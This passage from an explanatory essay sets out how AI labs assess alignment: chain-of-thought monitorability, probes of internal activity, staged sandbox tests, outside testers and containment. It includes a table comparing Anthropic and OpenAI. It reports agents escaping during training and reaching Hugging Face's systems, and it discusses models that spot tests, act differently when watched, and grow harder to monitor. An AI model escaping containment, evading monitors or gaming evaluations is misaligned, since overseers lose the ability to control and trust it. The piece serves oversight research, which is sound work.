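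Both companies also examine what a model writes while it reasons, before it gives an answer. This reasoning is still text, and a caring table could store Nora's deliberations as easily as her replies, so it is evidence about processing only if the model depends on it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) therefore measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. The paper acknowledges that these measures are imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

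Activity inside the network is harder for a model to fake, and both companies now use it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a monitoring system that starts by probing a model's internal activity. Other models then review its reasoning and tool use, and alert a person if necessary. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. The probes are a barometer in the earlier sense, in that they can be valuable without identifying anything the model wants.

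| Kind of evidence | Anthropic | OpenAI | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged situations | Over 1,800 weakened-sandbox scenarios, automated audits | Tests of restrictions and honesty, simulated office work | Behavior in tests, and elsewhere if the situations are new to the model |
| Written reasoning | Reviews of transcripts | Monitoring, which OpenAI expects to get harder | How the model reached its answer, if it relied on what it wrote |
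| Internal activity | Readings of whether the model suspects a test | Probes that trigger further review | Whether tests are representative; warning of bad actions |
| Outside testers | UK AI Security Institute, METR, Frontier Design | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Whether the company's own tests missed something |
| Containment | Sandboxes and monitoring of internal use | No live internet in training, several layers of isolation | Harm from a system that isn't aligned |

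Anthropic also uses internal evidence to find out how far it can trust its behavioral tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the procedure. An investigator reviews each transcript of an automated audit with tools for reading the network, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the model treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect this suspicion to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 on 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. OpenAI also saw more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra was aware of being tested than it saw in that model's predecessor.

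These findings are a reason to take the test-spotter in the worked example seriously, but they don't establish that either model is one. As cheema complains, Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how suspecting a test changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, for better or worse. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might take liberties because it thinks nothing is at stake, in which case the tests make it look worse than it is.

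Thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic considers some of its supporting claims weaker for the new model, including the one that relies on its alignment assessment, but thinks its conclusions had more support than they needed. He tentatively agrees that the risk is still low.

Someone who cares can suspect a test and still act the same way. Suppose Nora is 90% sure that the man asking about bridges is an actor sent by her supervisor. She still asks whether he is thinking of hurting himself, because there is a 10% chance that he isn't an actor. Anthropic asks something similar of Claude in its constitution, which, according to cheema, permits Claude to notice a test but encourages it to act as though the consequences might be real. A model that only wanted to pass would have no reason to act as though they might be.

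Researchers who can detect a model's suspicion that it is being tested could therefore try to weaken it and run the same scenarios again. In the worked example, ten passes left a 2 percent chance that the model was a test-spotter. If a test-spotter with no suspicion would misbehave in half the scenarios, ten more passes would reduce that chance to about 0.002 percent. This calculation assumes that the researchers have found all of the suspicion, but they may not be able to detect every way a model registers that it is being tested.
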